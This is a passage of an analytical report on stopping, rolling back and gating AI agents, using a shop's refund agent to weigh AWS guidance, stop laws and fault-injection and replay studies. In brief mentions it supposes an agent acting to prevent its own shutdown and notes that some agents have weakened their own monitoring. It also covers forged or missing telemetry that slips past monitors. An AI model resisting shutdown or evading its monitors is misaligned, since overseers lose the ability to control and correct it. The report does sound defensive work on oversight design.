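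The shop could likewise use the payment company's running total of refunds to block further payments immediately, and use slower audits to decide which version of the agent should serve customers.

Netflix had an easier problem, though. Its engineers had caused the fault themselves, so stopping the experiment removed it and returned viewers to a service known to work. They also ran experiments only during office hours and limited them to 5% of the traffic in any region, restrictions that don't apply to real faults.

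### What AWS advises for agents

In its agent guidance, AWS advises teams to prepare a routine rollback procedure in advance. The team designates one version as the behavioural baseline, and a rollback restores that version unless the team has formally promoted a newer one. The rollback should take less than five minutes and start either when a person approves it or when a CloudWatch alarm fires. A team that follows this advice may still get no rollback when its telemetry stops if it leaves the alarm's missing-data setting at the default.

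Five minutes is fast for replacing a prompt, but the shop's advertising agent, at $50 a minute, could spend another $250 in that time. Switching off a single capability can be quicker. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP05 Implement dynamic capability toggling* calls it disproportionate to take a whole agent offline to fix one feature. It recommends a control between the agent and its tools, so that operators can withdraw the refund tool without releasing a new version.

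AWS advises teams to define and test a fallback for each capability and to tell users when a feature is unavailable. This should help stop the agent from promising refunds it can no longer pay. AWS also recommends an alarm on how often agents use fallbacks. If the refund agent normally sends 3% of cases to staff and suddenly sends 15%, the refund tool may be failing even though nobody has switched it off.

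AWS rates the lack of behaviour versioning and rollback as a high risk and the lack of capability switches as a medium one, without explaining either rating. For an agent whose main danger is a payment tool, the lack of switches could well be the greater risk, because a restored version can still pay refunds.

If neither measure works, people have to do the agent's job. AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring* calls for emergency instructions that staff have rehearsed and can carry out without the agent's infrastructure. It also lists ways such plans fail: teams test each recovery mechanism separately but never all together, contact lists name people who have left, and some organisations store the instructions in a system that depends on the agent they are meant to replace.

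AWS's advice is sensible, and the failures it lists seem to come from real experience. But AWS does not report how often its customers' rollbacks succeed, or whether customers who rehearse them every quarter recover faster than those who don't.

### The case against fallback

Amazon's essay *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* argues that seldom-used fallbacks make outages worse. This argument is a problem for anyone who plans to keep an old version of an agent in reserve.

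Basiri and colleagues write that Netflix had less confidence in its fallbacks than in its normal operations because the fallbacks ran less often, and they give this as a main reason for building their platform. A fault in a fallback can stay hidden until the company needs it, because customers don't run into the fault in everyday use and prompt somebody to fix it.

A fallback can also add load to a system that is already under strain. Suppose the shop's February agent uses an older model, and the shop has kept enough capacity for it to handle 100 conversations a minute. On a busy day in November, the gate restores this agent while 600 customers a minute are arriving, so the agent turns away 500 in the first minute. If they all try again a minute later, along with 600 new customers, the agent faces 1,100. The restored agent then can't answer most customers, whereas the incumbent may have been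 wrong in 5% of its refunds.

Rehearsal reduces this risk but does not remove it. If the shop runs a drill every three months, a change that breaks the February version will go unnoticed for a month and a half on average. The drill may also be unrealistic. A test with 20 conversations on a quiet Tuesday would not have revealed the lack of capacity.

A stronger remedy is to keep the fallback in constant use. The shop could have the February version serve 5% of customers permanently. The team would have recent labels and would quickly notice if that version stopped working with the current order system. This largely answers the objection that nobody knows whether the old version still works.

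It doesn't resolve the objection about load, because a version that serves 5% of customers has to handle 20 times as many after a rollback. The shop would need to reserve that capacity and test it, perhaps by occasionally sending most of its customers to the old version during office hours. Both versions may also depend on the same model provider, payment company or order system, so a failure there would affect both.

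The shop would also need to plan which refunds to label. If the agents make 1,000 refunds a day and the auditors check 100 at random, only about five of those will come from the February version. That gives 100 labels over the 20 days of the shop's window for which labels are available. With an observed failure rate of 2%, the Hoeffding bound is 14.2%, far above the shop's 5% limit. If the auditors instead checked all 50 of the February version's daily refunds, the gate would have 1,000 labels, and the bound would be 5.9%, or 2.9% by the exact method. But that would take half the auditors' time, and 5% of customers would still permanently get an agent that the shop had chosen to replace.

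So the strongest part of the argument doesn't apply to an earlier policy that is used regularly, but keeping one in use is expensive. For many shops it may be cheaper to keep staff in practice at handling refunds, especially if some refunds already need their approval. Staff are a fallback too, and they get worse at handling refunds if they never do it.

### Legal duties to stop or suspend

None of these guides is legally binding, and the law provides little guidance on how to stop an agent. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may run again.

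Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Article 26(5) requires an organisation that uses such a system to suspend it if there is reason to consider that it presents a risk as the Act defines one. The Act's duties take effect in stages and depend on the type of system. The shop's refund agent may well fall outside the high-risk category.

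The Act does not define a safe state in enough detail. Perez adds that it leaves open who may order a suspension, what evidence they need and when operation may resume. A company that restored last month's version in response to a risk would presumably have to show that this version did not have the same fault.

As of early October 2026, the US Congress had not enacted any general power to stop AI systems, although a member had introduced a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act in July. An executive order from June recognises risks from agents but does not specify who may halt one. State AI laws, as Perez describes them, require reports, assessments or disclosures but do not give anyone the power to stop a running system.

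Korea's law on "intelligent informatization" does provide for an emergency shutdown, but only when an agency requests one.

### Who may stop an agent, and who bears the consequences

Perez argues that a "kill switch" is a misleading image because the switch is the easy part. An organisation also has to decide who may use it, what evidence is enough, and whose judgement counts when people disagree. At the shop, a support worker on the night shift might be the first to see that the agent is paying strangers. The shop has to decide whether that worker can withdraw the refund tool immediately or can only report the problem to an engineer who is asleep.

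A fatal escalator accident suggests that a deployment gate should give a named person the duty to act, as well as giving many people the power to do so. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Massachusetts, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. The stop button was marked and nobody needed permission to use it, but no rider did, and he died ten days later. Perez also describes the opposite danger, that someone who stops an escalator without cause can injure the people on it.

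If the night worker shuts down an agent that was working properly on the busiest day of the year, the lost sales are easy to count and everyone knows who caused them. If the worker leaves a faulty agent running, the losses may not appear in the customers' or the shop's accounts until weeks later, with no obvious person to blame. Perez argues that the law should assign responsibility for stops that fail, come too late or happen wrongly. Until it does, the shop could at least promise in writing not to punish workers for mistaken stops made in good faith.

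Someone outside a company may also stop its agent. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its most capable models for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down the public model. A business whose agent used that model would have needed a fallback on a different one, because rolling back its own prompt would not have got the agent running again.

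Perez studied how often anyone stops a harmful system, using some 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Two language models from different laboratories coded the incidents independently. Nobody stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis. Where a stop was possible but absent, in cases such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, there was mostly some practical means of stopping the system, but nobody had clear legal or institutional authority to use it. Cases involving physical harms or agents mostly lacked the technical ability to stop the system.

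The 80% figure probably overstates how rare stops are, because a system stopped before it does harm is unlikely to enter a database of harms. The figure also does not show that a stop would have helped in each case. The split between missing authority and missing ability is more useful to a gate's designers, though it depends on how well two language models could judge from incident reports what was possible.

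Unlike an escalator, a capable agent may act to prevent its own shutdown. Perez concludes that safeguards must sit outside the agent and not depend on its cooperation, and that limits on what it can do should be in place before anyone needs to stop it. The payment cap meets these conditions, but a rollback command fails them if the agent itself has to carry it out.

A company should also decide in advance when and how to restart a stopped agent. Anthropic's models returned in stages, ending with a worldwide release on July 1, after the company trained a new filter to block a demonstrated way around their safeguards. Perez notes that current rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect restarting. Without a written condition for restarting, the shop's managers might keep a repaired agent offline for weeks because nobody wants to approve it, or switch a faulty one back on as soon as the queue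 of customers gets too long.

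## Fault-injection experiments: lost telemetry, crashes and forbidden actions

A rule that requires a gate to stop an agent is of little use if the gate fails along with the rest of the system. Teams can test for this with fault injection. They first run the system normally for comparison, then introduce one fault, such as a crashed logging service or a forbidden action, and record whether the gate detects it, what the gate does and how long it takes.

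Fault-injection experiments need a record of what happened that is separate from the gate's own reports, because a broken gate may wrongly report success. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, kept one database for the changes that agents made to tickets and alerts and another for the agent software's own log. Comparing the two after a crash showed which changes the log had missed.

A forbidden action is the simplest fault to inject. In 100 of Xu's trials, an agent's permission was invalid or out of date. A gate that failed open let all 100 actions through, and one that failed closed let none through. This was almost inevitable because the fail-open gate ignored permissions. A more useful finding is that the simplest fail-closed gate handled as many actions per second as the fail-open gate.

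### Planted violations in a five-agent shop

In *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Pathak and Jain planted less obvious violations in a test system, an online shop where five agents handled European customers' personal data while processing orders. Each of the ten runs had 500 operations, including 25 violations (250 in total): missing consent, biased decisions, data sent to the wrong region, or unauthorised access.

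The gate reads telemetry from all five agents, applies 25 rules and chooses one of five responses: allow (level 0), alert, flag, redirect or quarantine (level 4). A quarantined agent loses its tools, its messages and its network access. The response becomes more severe as an agent's violations build up:

level = min(4, base level + ⌊recent violations / k⌋).

If k is 2, an agent whose violation would normally cause only an alert goes into quarantine once its recent history contains six violations. The gate also has a circuit breaker that immediately quarantines an agent if it commits more than 3k violations within a quarter of the history window, and only a person can then release it.

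The gate prevented 98.3% of the planted violations and wrongly acted against 0.9% of legitimate operations. A system that checked each agent separately prevented 78.8%. Pathak and Jain think the second system did worse because it could not follow data from one agent to the next. For example, an order agent can pass a customer's address to a shipping agent, which passes it to an analytics agent in the United States, and neither step looks wrong by itself.

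"Prevented" needs careful interpretation because the gate typically acted 127 milliseconds after the end of the step that broke the rule. It can therefore prevent harm only if the operation has further steps. It could stop an address partway along a chain of agents, but it would act too late to stop a refund sent in a single call. Pathak and Jain also credit a dashboard that enforced nothing automatically with preventing 27.1% of violations, which is hard to explain unless some of those violations would have failed anyway.

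A second test used 12,000 traces from 48 hours of operation, with no planted violations. Pathak and Jain report that the gate prevented 99.7% of violations and that about 37 escaped, but 37 is 0.3% of all the traces. If most traces contained no violation, as seems likely, much more than 0.3% of violations escaped.

### Forged and missing telemetry

Pathak and Jain then attacked the telemetry itself, by forging records or leaving them out.

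| Attack | Gate's default | Attacks that got through | Availability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged records | Fail closed | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| Forged records | Fail open | 18.4% | 0% |
| Missing records | Fail closed | 7.7% | 11.5% |
| Missing records | Fail open | 7.7% | 0% |

The gate detected 98.7% of the forgeries under either default. When it failed closed, only the undetected 1.3% got through. When it failed open, it let through another 17.1% that it had detected. But failing closed also reduced availability. The design fails closed only for high-risk operations, which were 18% of the total. If all the lost availability came from these operations, the gate refused nearly half of them.

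When records were missing, failing closed let through just as many attacks as failing open. The gate detected 92.3% of the gaps, and the other 7.7% got through either way because an undetected gap triggers neither default. Failing closed also reduced availability by 11.5%, so at face value the shop would gain nothing from it. But Pathak and Jain do not explain why the gate that failed open stopped every gap it detected, when it had let through many of the forgeries it detected. The table is a good reason to improve gap detection, but only weak support for failing open.

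To detect missing records, Pathak and Jain first counted events and raised an alarm when there were too few. This caught only 71% of gaps, because healthy agents also work in bursts. Their replacement uses a hidden Markov model to learn the usual sequence of events. For instance, an order agent starts up, validates an order, routes it and confirms it. The model treats these phases as states that can't be observed directly and learns which records each phase tends to produce. It then calculates the likelihood of the whole sequence of records. If a confirmation arrives without a validation, the likelihood drops, and the gate raises an alarm when it falls below a set threshold.

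The model needed about 8,000 normal traces, collected over 12 hours. Pathak and Jain set the threshold at the 5th percentile of these traces, so about 400 of them would have raised an alarm even though nothing was missing. With the same traffic, the shop would get about 800 such alarms a day. A signal sent every minute is a much simpler way to detect that a logging service has stopped completely. The model is worth using only to detect gaps when other logs are still arriving.

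Most of the gaps that the model missed occurred when agents retried or used fallbacks in ways that were not in its training data. A restored version of the agent may also produce a different sequence of records from the version it replaces, so the gate could be least able to detect lost telemetry just after a rollback. The shop should save a trained detector with each version of the agent.

Safeguards against forbidden actions can also fail at detection. In simulations by Qin and colleagues, the layer monitoring a robot detected only 24.8% of the cases in which a person came too close, so the robot's default response was irrelevant in the other three quarters.

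### How many wrongful stops to expect

Pathak and Jain also give an upper bound on the chance of quarantining an agent wrongly. Let ε be the share of telemetry records that noise corrupts, and let δ be the share of legitimate operations that the rules misjudge when the record is clean. Even if every corrupted record led to a quarantine, the chance would be at most

ε + (1 − ε)δ.

With ε at 2% and δ at 1.1%, the bound is 3.08%. The formula assumes that noise affects each record independently. In 10,000 simulations, the bound held only 84% of the time, and Pathak and Jain attribute the failures to correlated noise. They correct for this by multiplying the bound by 1 + ρ, where ρ is the correlation, which gives 3.70% when ρ is 0.2. The corrected bound held in 96% of simulations with correlated noise, so it is a good estimate rather than a guarantee. Correlation matters in practice because a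 failing log server is likely to corrupt many records at once.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, nearly all of them legitimate, and staff spend five minutes reviewing each wrongful intervention.

| Source of the rate | Rate | Wrongful interventions a day | Staff time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 0.9% | 90 | 7.5 hours |
| Bound with independent noise | 3.08% | 308 | 26 hours |
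| Bound with correlated noise | 3.70% | 370 | 31 hours |
| Without graded responses | 8.9% | 890 | 74 hours |

The last row comes from an experiment in which the gate could only allow or deny operations. It had to refuse borderline operations outright, which raised the rate of wrongful interventions from 1.1% to 8.9%. For an agent this busy, limiting wrongful stops to one a day would require a rate of 0.01%, 90 times lower than in the main test.

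Many of the 90 interventions in the first row might be alerts that leave the agent running, but the escalation formula counts them all because the gate cannot distinguish false alarms from real violations. At 90 a day, a false alarm occurs every 16 minutes on average. If k is 2 and the history window is one day, the gate would quarantine a faultless agent after about an hour and a half. The experiment was too short to reveal this, because a run of 500 operations produces only four or five false alarms, spread over five agents. Since a rule based on a count will eventually quarantine any agent that is busy enough, the shop should base escalation on the share of an agent's actions that raise alarms.

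The experiment also overstates how trustworthy an alarm would be in a normal shop. One operation in 20 was a violation, so about 85% of the alarms were correct. If only one in 1,000 were a violation, about 90% of the alarms would be false. A gate that automatically rolled back the agent after each alarm would then mostly replace versions that had not caused a violation.

### When the gate crashes during a canary

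Suppose the shop's gate gives a candidate 5% of customers but fails before it records the result. The candidate is serving customers, but the gate has no record that the shop approved it. The auditors might attribute the candidate's mistakes to the incumbent, and the shop would have incorrect labels for both.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines*, describe a failure of this kind. The software that measured a canary's success received a timestamp without a time zone and raised an error. The record showed a failed deployment while the new version kept running. To prevent this, they treat the canary as a provisional state, which has to end by a deadline:

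1. Before changing anything, the gate saves the current version's details and prepares a procedure to restore it.
2. It switches on the candidate and starts the canary.
3. If the canary succeeds before the deadline, the gate records that it has promoted the candidate.
4. If there is an error or the deadline passes, the gate first tries to restore the old version and only then writes the record. It writes "rolled back" if this worked and "failed" if it did not, in which case a person has to sort things out.

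The order in step 4 prevents false records. If the gate wrote "rolled back" before it finished the rollback, a crash in between could leave the candidate running but recorded as rolled back.

Qin and colleagues injected errors at twelve points, four each in measuring the canary, rolling back and writing the record. They ran 50 trials at each point with the rule and 50 without it, or 1,200 in all. The record matched the running version in all 600 trials with the rule, but in only 200 of the 600 without it.

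Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the gate without the rule was bound to fail at eight of the twelve points, because it never attempts a rollback. Each error also sends the program down a fixed path, so repeating a trial 50 times reveals little more than running it once. The trials are best understood as twelve checks that the software follows its design, all of which it passed.

In the 200 trials in which the rollback broke, the record was correctly marked "failed", but the candidate was still running at the end, so an accurate record does not make the system safe. The shop would need another response for this case, such as withdrawing the refund tool. The experiment did not test whether the old version did better work once it was restored.

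Half the trials with the rule finished within 63 milliseconds, and 95% finished within 335 milliseconds. These times are counted from the start of the release, and Qin and colleagues had shortened the canary from 30 seconds to 0.3 seconds. In production, an error near the end of the canary would therefore trigger a rollback about 30 seconds after the release began. The rollback itself added roughly 3 to 10 milliseconds in the slower trials.

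The design does not cover a forced kill, in which the operating system ends the gate's process without letting it respond. The restoring procedure may never run, or the gate may lose the procedure's result. After a restart, the record may still show a canary in progress, and a person has to find out which version is running. Qin and colleagues suggest writing each change to disk before making it, so that the gate can resume after a restart. If the deadline's timer runs in the same process, the kill stops the timer too. The shop could use permissions that expire unless a working gate renews them.

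### When the gate loses contact with other services

In *Sovereign Execution Broker*, He and Yu (2026) built a gate that uses expiring permissions. Their agents have no passwords or keys for the target systems. To make a change, an agent presents a signed certificate for that one action to a broker. The broker checks that nobody has revoked the certificate and that the target system has not changed since approval. It then makes the change with temporary credentials.

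The broker queries a revocation service every five seconds to check whether existing approvals are still valid, and it uses each response for at most five seconds. When He and Yu simulated a cut in this connection, the broker refused all 1,000 test requests once the last response had expired. While the connection worked, a revocation took effect after 2.6 seconds on average and 5.2 seconds at most.

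Whether 5.2 seconds is fast enough depends on what the agent can do in that time. The shop's advertising agent could spend $4.33, at $50 a minute. But about 1,250 Amazon cloud changes could go through at the prototype's peak rate of 240 a second. Amazon credentials the broker has already issued also last 15 minutes, although they cover only a narrow set of actions.

He and Yu also simulated 50 crashes of the broker. In 25 of them, the broker crashed before it contacted the target system, and nothing changed. In the other 25, it crashed during or just after the call. After each restart, it queried the target to check whether the change had gone through, and it recorded all 25 outcomes correctly without repeating any change. This is encouraging, but 25 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%.

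Xu tested what happens if the gate does not check the target after a crash. The agent crashed after making a change but before its log showed the change as complete. Each action carried an idempotency key that the target honoured, and no action happened twice. However, the software could determine the outcome in all 100 trials with the check on and in none of the 100 with it off. An idempotency key can therefore prevent a second refund, but it doesn't show whether the first one was issued.

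Xu then broke the part of the software that saves evidence of each action. The most careful configuration will not mark an action as complete without this evidence, so it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved, although they may have gone through. *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (2026) calls such a missing record an assurance gap, because operators may need the record to justify an action or recover from it safely. For the shop, failing closed at this stage is too late, since the refund may already have been sent. The gate should confirm that it can write to the log before it releases the payment. The log could still fail after this check, but a long outage would no longer leave hundreds of refunds in doubt.

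This much checking is slow. Xu's most careful configuration handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the one that failed open. On the slower of two test machines, it handled three a second, or about 259,000 a day, which is plenty for the shop's refunds.

Strict checks can also block good work. In a simulated workload, He and Yu's broker rejected 4.2% of requests when it was set to reject a request after any change in the target system, even an edited description. At that rate, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would be refused 420 times. If the broker is down, no agent can change anything.

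Malomgré and Simoens propose a rule for safety checks that take too long. The gate blocks high-risk actions and opens an urgent audit. It may allow lower-risk actions, but it must log them and send them for review. If timeouts continue, a circuit breaker puts the whole system into a degraded mode. Neither of their two demonstrations measured how well the rule works. If the same outage takes down both the check and the logs, the gate cannot log lower-risk actions and so cannot allow them under the rule. The shop therefore needs to decide in advance whether the agent may still answer questions during such an outage.

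### From chosen faults to production

In the gate experiments, researchers mostly tested their own software against faults they had chosen. Such tests can find mistakes in how a team implemented its design, but they are much less likely to find a fault the team never imagined.

The choice of faults can also change the results. In *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) planted bugs in OpenStack, a platform for running cloud services, using a catalogue of known bug patterns and two language models. In the same 20 functions, bugs from the catalogue caused one service crash and seven silent failures, in which an operation reported success but left something unusable. Bugs from DeepSeek-Coder, one of the models, caused six crashes and two silent failures. A team that tested its gate only with DeepSeek-Coder's bugs would probably overestimate how well the gate works,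 because crashes are easier to notice than silent failures.

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documented 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant agent. They lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, and a person reading the agent's output discovered about 70% of them. These figures don't show how well automatic checks work overall, because Wu included only failures that the checks had missed at first. In a review of 15 incidents, Wu found that the existing audit could not have fully caught any of them in advance, but that the checks added afterwards would have largely blocked 13 from recurring. Fault injection is likely to be similarly good at preventing repeat failures, since a team can easily recreate a failure it has already seen.

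Fault injection can also show whether a check works at all. In Wu's system, 67 checks had run empty code for months and passed every time. Wu discovered this by deliberately creating a violation that a new check was meant to catch and seeing the check pass. In another incident, diagnostic tools lacked permission to inspect a failed backup and returned nothing, which the system recorded as normal. A gate that makes the same mistake would treat lost telemetry as normal operation.

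Even complete telemetry may not reveal what is wrong. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted ten kinds of fault in five agent systems and asked language models to identify them from the telemetry. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right kind in 24.8% of cases. The models almost never recognised a bypassed guardrail from a single run, because the log shows only that the forbidden request passed its check. If a gate cannot identify the fault, there is little basis for expecting an earlier version of the agent to do better, which matters when choosing between restoring that version and stopping the agent.

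Planted violations also don't adapt to the gate. Pathak and Jain acknowledge that they don't know how many violations their gate would prevent if an agent changed its behaviour to avoid detection. An agent that weakened its own monitoring, as some agents have done, would be a harder test than any of the 250 violations they planted.

The shop can still learn a lot by testing its own gate in a copy of its system with a dummy payment account. It could shut down the logging service, have the agent attempt a $5,000 refund, and kill the gate halfway through a canary. Each test takes minutes and has a clear correct result. The shop should repeat the tests after every change to the gate, and occasionally ask someone who did not build the gate to choose the faults.

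## Replay and load experiments: whether reverting improves results

A gate that passes all of these tests could still make results worse, because the version it restores may perform worse than the one it removes. Researchers can test for this with replay or load experiments. In a replay experiment, they feed recorded data to several systems in the original order and compare the results. In a load experiment, they send artificial traffic to a running service, cause a fault, and measure how customers would have fared under each response to it.

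### How RAR decides

Sadeghian and colleagues ran an unusually thorough replay experiment. Their system, Retrain-Alert-Rollback (RAR), supervises a classifier. After each prediction, RAR can let the classifier continue, retrain it, alert a person or roll back.

RAR updates its metrics live, except those that need labels, which it updates after a delay. In the main experiments, this delay was 800 predictions. RAR can therefore react to a broken data feed within a few cases, but it cannot detect that a new model is inaccurate until at least 800 predictions later.

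It retrains only if three conditions hold:

1. A drift detector has raised an alarm.
2. At least 70% of the retraining window has labels. The window starts where the drift seems to have begun and holds up to 2,700 cases.
3. The current model's accuracy has fallen by at least five percentage points from its level before the drift.

If the alarm sounds but either of the other conditions fails, RAR alerts a person and keeps the current model.

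A retrained model then goes through a two-stage canary. It handles 20% of cases until 300 of them have labels, then every case until 600 have labels, while the old model stays ready. RAR restores the old model if the new one is less accurate by more than a set margin, if it does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or if the inputs look corrupted. The margin test has no guaranteed error rate, unlike the certificate in Drift2Act. Disagreement between the two models is not enough for a rollback, because a good new model should disagree with the old one after the right answers have really changed.

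If labels stop arriving during a canary, a timer eventually expires, and RAR restores the old model and alerts a person. This fails closed only for the new model, since customers go back to the old one, whose falling accuracy started the process.

After a rollback, RAR cannot retrain for a period that depends on the cause. If the inputs were corrupted, this hold lasts up to 5,000 cases and nothing can override it, but it ends early once 200 cases in a row look clean. If the new model was simply poor, the hold lasts 1,500 cases, and RAR can end it early if accuracy collapses while labels are plentiful and the inputs are clean. If both causes led to the same long hold, RAR would still be unable to retrain when a real change arrived soon after a corrupted feed had recovered.

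### How long one cycle takes

Replacing a model this way takes time, which Sadeghian and colleagues estimate, in cases, as

L ≈ max(D, τ + θW) + (τ + W₁/p) + (τ + W₂).

Here D is the time the detector needs to notice the drift, τ is the label delay, θ is the share of the retraining window W that must have labels, W₁ and W₂ are the labelled cases that the two canary stages need, and p is the share of traffic in the first stage. With the default settings, and a detector that needs no more than 2,690 cases, this gives

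(800 + 0.7 × 2,700) + (800 + 300/0.2) + (800 + 600) = 2,690 + 2,300 + 1,400 = 6,390.

If conditions change more than once every 6,390 cases, RAR is still adapting to one change when the next arrives. The label delay appears three times in the formula, so if labels take ten days, the shop would need more than 30 days to adopt a new version this way. Fraudsters who changed their story every three weeks would always change it again before the shop had adapted.

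### What the replays found

The experiment used 13 data streams. Eight were real, including electricity prices, airline flights, weather and readings from insect sensors. The other five were real streams into which the researchers had inserted a drift or a fault at a known point. They compared six strategies whose decisions ignore the price of retraining:

- never respond
- retrain on a fixed schedule
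- retrain whenever the detector raises an alarm, and release the new model immediately
- only send alerts
- retrain on an alarm, but with the canary and rollback
- the full RAR system

A seventh strategy retrains on an alarm only if the expected gain in accuracy is large enough to justify retraining. The first six strategies each ran 30 times on each stream, for a total of 2,340 runs. The repeats differed only in which cases went to the new model during a canary, so the 30 runs are not 30 independent tests.

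The score, called net utility, is

correct predictions − ρ × (retrainings + 0.05 × alerts + 0.2 × rollbacks),

where ρ is the price of one retraining, measured in wrong predictions. At the reference price of ρ = 1, a retraining costs as much as one mistake.

Sadeghian and colleagues expected the full system to do best on most combinations of stream and price. At the reference price, it was best on none of the 13 streams, though it clearly beat alarm-triggered retraining on three. Removing only the canary raised utility on 11 streams, lowered it on one and left it unchanged on one. The table shows average scores on five of the streams. The last column shows the full system's score plus the measured effect of removing the canary.

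| Stream | Never respond | Retrain on schedule | Retrain on alarm | Full system | Full system without canary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 32,430 | 33,157 | 32,538 | 32,623 | 34,241 |
| Insect sensors, abrupt changes | 171,634 | 194,122 | 187,024 | 189,793 | 201,647 |
| Forest cover | 237,095 | 391,981 | 401,208 | 372,416 | 386,658 |
| Airline flights | 289,503 | 324,869 | 330,968 | 302,233 | 320,170 |
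| Corrupted inputs, then real drift | 24,956 | 31,687 | 31,093 | 31,300 | 32,920 |

By this calculation, the system without its canary would have scored highest on four of the 13 streams, including three in the table. The conditions for retraining seem to have helped on those four, and the canary reduced the benefit.

RAR can roll back only during a canary, so removing the canary also removes every rollback. The experiment therefore tests whether to undo a release during its canary, not the shop's harder decision of whether to restore last month's version after the current one has been running for weeks.

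The canary did harm partly because it kept old models in service longer, and these were often bad after a drift. It also rejected many new models that would have done better, with up to 57 rollbacks per run on the forest-cover data. Sadeghian and colleagues calculate that 600 labelled cases are enough to detect only an advantage of at least 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on how often the two models disagree. Detecting a one-point advantage takes between 1,695 and 6,782 cases, which the shop would need 17 to 68 days to collect at 100 labels a day. Even an accurate comparison covers only the canary period, and the chosen model may then serve 10,000 cases that look different.

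The result on corrupted data is more surprising, because rollback was meant for this case. The researchers altered the airline data subtly enough to escape the input checks. In 22 of 30 runs, RAR rolled back for poor quality after the corruption began. Yet it made about 25,800 fewer correct predictions than alarm-triggered retraining, with an accuracy of roughly 56% against 61%, and it did worse in every run. This was partly because RAR's retrained models learned from fewer examples. The corruption also left the right answers unchanged, so RAR gained nothing by discarding examples from before the alarm.

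### When the full system helped

At ρ = 1, the penalty for retraining is negligible. The full system retrained about 60 times per run on the forest-cover data and lost about 60 points out of 372,416 as a result. As ρ rises, a strategy that retrains less often looks better. On four streams, the full system beat all three of the simplest alternatives (never responding, the fixed schedule and alarm-triggered retraining) over some range of ρ.

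| Stream | Range of ρ in which the full system beat all three |
|---|---|
| Corrupted inputs, then real drift | 41 to 1,013 |
| Inserted abrupt drift | 237 to 961 |
| Forest cover | 146 to 1,706 |
| Forest cover with inserted gradual drift | 162 to 1,984 |

Below each range, frequent retraining was worth its price, and above it, doing nothing was best. The shop could find its place in the table by dividing the cost of preparing a new version by the cost of a wrong refund. If these are $8,000 and $80, ρ is 100, which falls within only one of the four ranges. At ρ = 100, the full system beat the price-aware strategy on five streams, but when ρ was 10 or less, the price-aware strategy won on ten.

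The time between changes also mattered. On three streams, the changes were far enough apart for RAR to finish a cycle, and at the reference price it beat alarm-triggered retraining on two of them. On the other four, the changes were too close together, and RAR lost on three and roughly tied on the fourth. This fits the formula, but seven streams are few, and one of the two wins became a loss with another type of classifier.

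On the five streams where the start of the drift was known, RAR also made between an eighth and a third as many retrainings before that point as the alarm-triggered strategy. With abrupt drift, it made 60 across all 30 runs, compared with 510. Some of these early retrainings may have been justified, because the underlying data contained drift of its own. RAR still had the lower utility on four of the five streams, so at the reference price it gained little by waiting. An organization whose staff must review every new version might place more value on having fewer early retrainings.

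The evidence for separate holds is weaker. In the planned test, neither the separate holds nor a single long one was still in force when the real drift arrived, so the test could not distinguish them. Sadeghian and colleagues then built a new stream in which the drift came 500 cases after the corruption ended. The single hold was still in force in all 30 runs and the separate holds in none. Accuracy was 62.5% with the single hold and 67.0% with separate holds. The result shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers chose the timing so that the two designs would differ. If the drift had come 200 cases earlier, both designs would still have had a hold in force.

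### Average results and rare losses

A defender of the canary could object that average utility is the wrong measure. Suppose the shop gains $100 a day by releasing new versions without a canary, but once in 500 days a bad version pays out $40,000. The loss averages $80 a day, so skipping the canary looks better by $20 a day, but the payout would bankrupt a shop with $30,000 in the bank. A 100-day replay would also have an 82% chance of containing no such payout, in which case the canary would appear to cost $100 a day and save nothing.

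Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, illustrate the same problem with a program that causes no harm in 90 runs and 100 units of harm in each of ten others. Its average harm is 10, well within a budget of 25, but the worst tenth of runs average 100. They also found this pattern in simulated robots, where one standard training method kept average harm at 19 but the worst tenth of runs averaged 139.

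RAR's designers anticipated the objection and chose tail measures in advance, including the worst result across the 30 runs and the largest temporary fall in accuracy. Both measures give little evidence that the canary helps. The full system's worst run scored lower than the worst run of alarm-triggered retraining on ten streams, higher on two and practically the same on one. Its largest fall in accuracy was smaller on five streams, larger on six and equal on two. Adding only the canary to alarm-triggered retraining reduced the largest fall on six streams and increased it on six others.

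These figures are evidence against the idea that RAR prevents unnoticed disasters on these streams, but they don't show whether it would prevent them for the shop. Every mistake in the experiment loses one point, so none can represent an error as serious as sending $5,000 to a stranger. The 30 runs also differ only in the choice of canary cases on one fixed stream, so the worst run doesn't show the worst that could happen. To test the objection properly, researchers would have to give errors different penalties and include rare, expensive events.

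Such a test needs a lot of data. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on approving business agents for release, warns that estimates are weak when few cases fall in the tail. If the shop audits 2,000 refunds and cares about the worst 0.1%, its estimate would be based on only two refunds. The paper also recommends fixing the measure of loss, the share of cases that counts as the tail and the acceptable limit before looking at results.

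A safeguard that lowers average performance doesn't necessarily protect against rare losses either. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter safety constraints in a navigation task with many hazards. The robots almost stopped doing their task, yet the worst tenth of runs still caused more than five times the permitted harm. In simulated running tasks, however, several methods made the worst runs safe without ruining performance. So the shop can't assume that an expensive canary will protect it from rare losses. It has to check which losses the canary would have caught, and a cap in the payment service may catch the largest ones for less money.

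### A service that changed its own settings

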